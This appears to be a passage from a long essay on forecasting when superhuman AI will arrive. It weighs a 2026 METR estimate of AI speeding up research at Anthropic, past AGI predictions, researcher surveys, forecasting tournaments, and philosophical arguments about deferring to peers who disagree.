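which is 3 if *s* is a half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of four- to ninefold. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the current figure may be around ten. It would be as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for each day that passed outside.

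Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal polls, estimating their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, which seems right given the 2025 trial. The answers agree with Cotra's estimate, but her figure depends on labour and computing power mattering equally and on METR being right about the doubling.

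Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Cotra notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. So the 80% figure, which matters most to the forecast, has the least public evidence behind it.

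### How far should the surprise move a forecast?

When an event occurs that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the model predicts progress that is too slow, something unlikely has happened, or the report of the event is mistaken. Bayes' rule can assign a probability to each explanation.

In an invented example, Emil relies entirely on Kokotajlo's version of the model and so gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. He thinks METR had a 60% chance of publishing an estimate like this if the speed-up is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises his probability from 4% to 20%.

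But Emil shouldn't have trusted the model completely. Suppose he had given it 80% of the weight and kept 20% for the possibility that it was too slow, in which case a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. He would have started with a probability of about 9% that the speed-up was real, and the same report would have raised that to 38%. It would also have lowered his trust in the model from 80% to about 66%. If he also gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 if the speed-up is real and 10% if it isn't, his forecast for 2027 is 33%, compared with 70% if he took the speed-up as settled.

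Much therefore depends on how often METR would publish such a figure by mistake. METR says it wouldn't be surprised by a true rate of 1.3, so the figure can't be rare in worlds where AI has contributed little. Several other facts point the same way:

- Different choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.
- Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, so that part of the speed-up was the company catching up with its rivals.
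- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones AI has been getting better at fastest.
- According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

The estimate may also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, and AI may soon take over more of the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. The removed evidence could also be stronger than what remains, as Mowshowitz suspects. Because METR saw the removed evidence, its conclusion deserves more trust than the public figures alone would support.

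Mowshowitz was less surprised than the AI Futures Project and made only a minor update. He points out that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before. Someone who had already allowed for a speed-up of 1.5 has much less to change than the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

It helps to decide in advance what evidence would change a forecast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author committed to radically shorter timelines if AI really helped Anthropic's staff as much as working four times faster would, but thought this very unlikely at the time. Cotra's estimate would meet that condition. The author's commitment makes it harder to decide later that a fourfold speed-up didn't matter, or that much weaker evidence is enough.

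Lifland and colleagues moved much further than Emil. They reran the AI Futures Model and kept only simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those histories is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of just 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later. This filtering assumes METR's estimate is correct, and it relies on rare histories from a model that has just been wrong about the present. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

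They also extended several simpler trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An error in Anthropic's figures would shift several of the dates at once.

How long any of these trends can continue depends on what might stop them. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study. That is a fair reason to extend the recent trend through most of 2027. METR's study offers no comparable evidence for later years, so a forecaster who extends the trend further is relying mostly on the fact that it has lasted so far.

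## How have forecasts that looked extreme fared so far?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1960s, and many of those dates have passed without it. More recently, researchers have collected forecasts on narrower questions, such as how AI will score on a particular test a year later, and most of those forecasts underestimated progress. The two records can be used to argue opposite sides, but both are less informative than they look because we can only check forecasts whose dates have passed.

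### Dates that came and went

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

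| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1965 | Machines that can do any human work | By 1985 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, as quoted | 1970 | Average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 to 2020 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
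| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Open |

Simon's miss was worse than Good's. Good claimed only slightly better than even odds, and someone who says 51% should be wrong nearly half the time. Simon gave no probability, but if he meant 95%, his penalty on the logarithmic score is about four times Good's.

Three of the forecasts could still come true. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has consistently forecast 2029 since the 1990s, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by then. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his three dates in a 2011 interview.

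Legg's median of 2028 looks close to the boldest current forecasts, but his 2011 probabilities no longer support it. Drawing straight lines between his three figures gives a 42% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026. Someone who kept those probabilities and learned only that it hadn't arrived by then would rescale the remaining 58% to 100%, which gives a 14% chance by the end of 2028 and a median of about 2040. In 2023, Legg still gave even odds by 2028, and to hold that view he needed more evidence that AI was close than he had in 2011.

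### Why the failures come first

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of such predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, in 2012. They examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date. More than a third of the dated predictions said AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. They found no sign of the popular theory that people tend to predict AI will arrive just in time for their own old age.

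Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace later traced this to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead is still a reason for suspicion, because if people in every decade say "about twenty years", another such prediction is very little evidence about the date.

The long run of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than people usually assume, because until AGI arrives, a forecast can only be proved wrong by being too early. Suppose that in 2000 a hundred people each predict a different year for AGI, from 2001 to 2100, and that it arrives in 2040. By the end of 2026, 26 of them have been proved wrong, all for being too early. In 2040 the count will be 39 too early, one right and 60 too late.

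Until AGI arrives, the only predictions of its date that can be settled are those that were too early. Counting these failures adds no evidence beyond the fact that AGI hasn't been built, which estimates based on waiting times already account for. A failed forecast is more useful when we know the method behind it. Moravec was right about the speed of computers but his forecast still failed, which is evidence against his assumption that computing power would be enough.

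### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid the selection bias of famous predictions because respondents aren't chosen for having said something memorable. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has since asked researchers nearly the same questions four times.

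| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for the first milestone fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. If the researchers had learned nothing new, it would have fallen only to 37, because eight years had passed. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared.

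That jump doesn't seem to come from a detailed reassessment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares forecasts for 32 specific tasks that researchers had assessed in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates for those tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the date for doing everything moved thirteen years earlier. Researchers may have realised that success at many separate tasks would add up to more than they had thought, or they may just have been impressed by recent progress in AI.

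The wording of the question matters as much as the year of the survey. In 2023, AI Impacts found another wording effect besides the gap between tasks and occupations. Half the respondents were asked when the chance of reaching the milestone would be 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half were asked how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues average the two versions because they don't know which is more accurate.

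The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. A few respondents put full automation so far off that the mean wait for a 50% chance was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) uses medians and merges the questions about tasks and occupations. This gives 2073 for the same 2023 survey, for which AI Impacts had reported 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. He has little confidence that medians are the better choice, but he is much surer that reporting a single year hides how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

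AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same, so the change between surveys is better evidence than any one date. Differences in who responds could still distort that change. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest round and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. In the journal version of the 2023 study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance about that round.

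Even the people who run such panels can misread the answers. In LEAP's first report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. Someone certain that progress will be slow could still expect some colleagues to disagree. An update to *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after critics complained.

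AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have moved both earlier and later. According to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), the site's date for a strong form of AGI had slipped to about November 2033 by March. Some of the people who follow AI most closely also moved their dates later that winter. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041.

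### *AI 2027* slips and recovers

When Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors began writing *AI 2027*, its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median, Eli Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland calls the scenario a compromise, because a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. By April 2025, when the scenario came out, 2027 was only the authors' most likely year. The group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than an Automated Coder. Lifland distrusted the model and put his own median at 2030.

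Their dates then moved later. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Some news articles treated this as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had shifted gradually. In February they graded the scenario and found that events had moved at about two-thirds of the pace it predicted. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that the AI 2027 authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those years match their earlier medians for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than AGI.

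That same month they brought the dates forward again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. New models had kept METR's time horizon on its faster trend, so both men shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

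By August the group estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones.

Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, so the changes of direction shouldn't count against them. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier three times in a row, which might mean that they reacted too little each time, but three moves are too few to tell.

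The figures aren't perfectly comparable either. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Before that, its members had not agreed on what to assume. The project also dropped some older predictions from the grading, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so part of the rise from two-thirds to 70–90% may come from the change in which predictions were graded.

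The scenario also made predictions that a single speed can't summarise. Its section on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, was close to what happened. For mid-2026, it predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state control and that the leading American company would secure itself against organised criminals. The group counts both predictions as wrong. The scenario's largest measured error was to overestimate public concern about AI, which people had barely begun to name as a top concern in the chosen poll.

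Forecasters who hadn't written a famous scenario also changed their minds during 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. This is a modest update, equivalent to treating a few months of news as evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. The author warned that the numbers were unstable.

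### Forecasts with a score

Revised dates show what people came to believe. Testing whether they were right requires collecting forecasts of near-term events and waiting for the outcomes.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard contest for school pupils, by 2025. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

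By Bayes' rule, that result favours the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of 3.7. The institute later calculated that, across the tournament's four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse despite their better general record.

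A different group did better: the 421 people who took part in a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, forecasting the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Futures Project. The forecasters were mostly followers of AI Digest on X or readers of its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, generally five years or less. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

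| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where 1 matches a human expert | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software fixes | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
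| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too pessimistic on two. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

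The forecasters' worst error on AI's progress was on revenue, which was almost double their median forecast. Part of the reason is that the survey gave them an outdated revenue figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. But even from the right starting figure, about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters assumed would have brought revenue to only $19 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

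### The year almost everyone was too slow

Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. His October 2026 review compares his own forecasts, and those of the experts, superforecasters and public, with what had happened since. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was bolder than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that.

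Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

AI reached or came close to some of these forecasts within weeks. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median forecasts of all three groups were between three and three and a half hours, and METR published a result of just over three hours before the survey closed.

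Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% also doubles it from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to add two points again and expect 12%.

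The review deserves slightly less weight for two reasons. First, Todd scored year-end forecasts in October, when those that AI had already beaten could be counted as too slow, but those it had not yet reached could not be counted as too fast. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies may yet prove too high. Old AGI dates have the opposite problem, because only the early ones have had time to fail. Second, the questions overlap. If AI in general improved faster than people expected, their forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue would all be too low, so a dozen misses could have a single cause.

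Still, neither problem could explain the whole gap between a forecast of 32% and a score of 94%. Superforecasters have also raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute found that their average rose by 0.39 on Silver's ten-level scale between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, about twice as much as the experts' average. The public's average rating hardly changed.

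### Mathematics

The largest error concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, compared with roughly 2050 the year before.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems, using an average of three hours of computing on each. In November, according to his *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

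If the yearly chance of success is constant, a thirty-year median implies about a 4% chance of success within the first 21 months, which is how long it took. That is a bad miss, about as bad as giving an election winner a 4% chance. It casts doubt on the researchers' sense of how fast AI was improving at mathematics, but someone with a wide distribution could accept the early result without concluding that everything they believed was wrong.

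The survey dates didn't fit together well. The researchers surveyed expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to solve a hard maths problem until 2054. Different people answered the two questions, but the order is still strange and suggests that many had not thought much about either.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd gave only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025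 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Loud predictions and quiet statistics

Company leaders have made the opposite error. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI and had graded five by September. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed were Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

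One in five is a poor record, but the site selects attention-grabbing predictions, and its yes-or-no verdicts treat a delay of months like a delay of decades. For example, the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Observer reports. That was later than Amodei predicted, and true of one unusual company, but closer than forecasts that put such things in the 2030s. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Hinton's prediction dates from 2016 and would need a much larger allowance for delay.

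Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment. Economists have generally doubted even the effects people claim to see. According to Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, they attribute rising graduate unemployment to high interest rates and think some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management. Some consumer products have also disappointed, including OpenAI's attempt to let people shop at Walmart from inside ChatGPT.

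People who expected AI to spread slowly predicted this correctly. It is weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because many people who forecast early dates expect AI to automate AI research first, so they should also have expected fairly normal GDP in 2026. A large rise in unemployment would have been more informative, since few people on either side expected one so soon.

### From next year's scores to the date of superintelligence

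Epoch AI found that forecasters in the 2025 survey who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 or earlier were about as accurate overall on the 2025 benchmarks as those who gave later dates. The first group made bolder benchmark forecasts, and the second scored very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. This only partly tests whether people who forecast the 2025 benchmarks well are also good at forecasting 2035.

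One explanation is that people can forecast similar benchmark scores but disagree about what high scores mean. Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil are an example. Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades, mostly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. If he and Lifland both forecast 40% on FrontierMath and the result is 41%, the likelihood ratio between their timelines is 1. Only a question on which their forecasts differ can provide evidence for one timeline over the other, and most of the questions scored so far weren't written for that purpose.

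The test also covered a narrow range of views. Nine in ten of the forecasters expected machines to surpass people by 2040, so the "long" timelines in the comparison were mostly in the 2030s. We can't infer from it how people who expect superintelligence in 2080 would have done. Opinions varied much more in the tournament, and the institute found no relationship there either between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about the long-run risks.

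Members of the AI Futures Project did well in the 2025 survey. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. All three did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress. The list includes only staff who agreed to be named, and Lifland stayed anonymous because he was choosing the scoring method. Ajeya Cotra came third. According to the post, the median forecaster was about right on benchmarks, which on a naive reading would put human-level machines on track for 2030. That reading depends on a link between benchmarks and human-level AI that Erdil disputes and the survey didn't test.

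General research on forecasting gives another reason for caution. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Nobody yet knows how quickly their skill fades as questions become less ordinary. People's skill probably fades in a similar way, and the arrival of superintelligence is an even less ordinary subject than those conditional questions.

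Famous successes are easy to overrate because some forecasts turn out right by luck. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right but lists some errors. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had said, and the flood of AI propaganda he expected had not appeared. People remember the essay because it turned out well. If 1,000 people write such accounts and each has a 1% chance of being roughly right by luck, about ten of them will seem to have had unusual foresight.

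*AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement, because thousands of people read it before they knew what would happen. If the group's grading is right, events have moved somewhat more slowly than it described, but much faster than most experts expected. Its central claim, that automated research will take AI from human level to superintelligence within months, can't be tested yet because AI has not reached that stage.

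## How much humility is warranted, and does it favour late dates?

Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about superintelligence. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that everyone's forecast should reflect that disagreement. He thinks people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, and give substantial probability to dates from a few years to many decades away.

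### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's main reason is that well-informed people still disagree, even though they have all responded to the evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a nation of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think that an equally able person who disagrees is very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, yet among equals this happens half the time. Many of the people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all of their evidence well.

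He adds that many of these forecasters have broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a probability curve for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the curves overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a mix of the three would be a reasonable forecast. In every leading estimate that Epoch AI collected that year, the probability took at least 50 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

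A mixture is usually broader than the forecasts that go into it. If *T* is the arrival date, its variance in an equal mixture is

$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=\overline{\sigma^{2}}+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$$

where the first term is the average of the forecasters' own variances and the second is the variance of their mean dates. Suppose one forecaster's mean is 2030 and another's is 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years. The mixture has a standard deviation of about 11 years, and most of its probability lies near 2030 or 2050. Averaging the two dates would give 2040, which both forecasters consider unlikely.

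### When equals disagree

Philosophers have studied simpler disagreements. David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, because they have no evidence about who made the mistake beyond their conflicting answers. In 2007 Adam Elga defended a general rule, the equal weight view. Under this rule, a person who learns that someone disagrees should be as confident of being right as they would have been before thinking the question through, had they known only the circumstances of the disagreement. Two equally reliable people should therefore each be 50% confident of being right.

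Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that for nearly all beliefs, a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally able person. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only that they are equally reliable should say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam then moved back towards 80% because of the shape of the leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice, since he had already considered them in reaching 80%.

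The Brier score supports this. If the tree is an oak, a forecast of 60% gets a penalty of 0.16, while picking Adam's or Beatrice's number at random gets 0.20 on average. If it isn't an oak, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.40.

Larger groups do better still, as long as their members make separate mistakes. If *n* people each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is

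$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging a hundred people's forecasts cuts the error to a tenth of one person's if their errors are independent, but only to 71% if the errors have a correlation of one half. AI forecasters read one another and study the same benchmarks, so a large panel may be little more reliable than a small one.

Deciding who counts as an equal is also hard. Elga noted that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about dozens of connected moral questions, so they may never have considered each other equally reliable. The same is true of Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about what benchmarks measure as well as about dates. But a forecaster who treats everyone with different views about AI as less reliable will defer only to people who already agree with them.

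Lewis asks anyone who wants to overrule the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that the experts have a poor record isn't enough unless your own is better. By this test, forecasters who did well on recent benchmark questions deserve some extra weight. They deserve less of it on superintelligence, because those questions didn't cover it.

People with private evidence can make it public and see whether the experts change their minds. Outsiders can't run that test on the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. They also shouldn't assume that this evidence is decisive, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

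### Yudkowsky against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against modesty of this kind, which *Book review* (2017) loosely defines as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. Yudkowsky thinks the right amount of deference depends on what an institution rewards. An amateur shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, because any professional who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. Central bankers get no such reward, and Yudkowsky had sided with critics who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money.

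By this standard, a forecasting panel's consensus on AGI deserves less deference than a market price. But independent forecasters also have imperfect incentives, because they have their own reputations and causes.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational people who start from the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky accepts that when two trusted peers never converge, at least one of them is making a mistake. But neither can tell from the disagreement alone who is wrong, and he doesn't think the one who reasoned well has to move halfway toward the other. He suspects that modesty is popular partly because people doubt themselves and worry about their status.

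Too much modesty can also harm a group. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation in which people take turns guessing the weight of a cow, and each announces a blend of their own estimate and the average so far. The more they defer to the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the truth. If each guess is 90% the average and 10% the person's own estimate, about half of the first person's error remains in the average after a thousand guesses, compared with a thousandth if nobody defers.

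The discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty* also contains a remedy, which is for people to keep two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also allows for everyone else's views. They should usually act on the second but publish the first, so that others can combine independent judgements. Forecasters of superintelligence rarely say which they are giving.

Strong modesty may undermine itself. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation* asks what a modest person should do if the experts on knowledge reject strong modesty. Deferring to them would mean giving up the rule of deferring to experts.

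The milder claim, that persistent disagreement among able people should reduce confidence, survives these objections, but it doesn't favour late dates. Someone whose estimate is close to the LEAP experts' 2050 and who takes the AI Futures Project seriously has to give more probability to the next few years, just as someone whose estimate is close to 2027 has to give more to the 2040s.

### Did November justify narrower forecasts?

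Ord published his case in March 2026 and gave the same median of 2038 in July, before METR reported on Anthropic. In July he gave several reasons why AGI could be more than a decade away:

- Each time AI masters a benchmark, nobody knows how many further abilities it still lacks.
- Computing power has grown partly because companies redirected existing chip production to AI, which they can't keep doing.
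- The recent leaps came in tasks like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.
- Researchers may still need new concepts.

He nevertheless couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues estimate that progress at the recent pace will probably be enough to reach that milestone by the end of 2027. They admit that their analysis, which they published quickly, may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

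Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the view that such shortages would limit progress early. They could still limit it later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

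Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar distinction in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People with long timelines often expect a lack of data from outside AI research to hold AI back, and a report on how fast Anthropic does AI research gives them no reason to change their minds about that.

Suppose Frida previously saw a 20% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 and, if it did, a 20% chance that AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would follow by the same date. This gives a 4% chance of both. If METR's report raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of both rises to 12%. To reach 35%, the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range, the second figure would also have to rise, to 58%.

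Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps Anthropic's researchers as much as some calculations suggest. He estimates that if it let them work seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. In OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers from this a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12% faster. But the OpenAI figure excludes the help that GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from a different company.

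Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments explains much of the rest. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. Multiplying this by his figure for the researchers gives about 1.4, which is within METR's plausible range but well below its estimate of nearly two. He expects the true help from AI to be somewhat larger than the survey implies, though.

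Evidence from other companies is also mixed. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up, but the company's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's.

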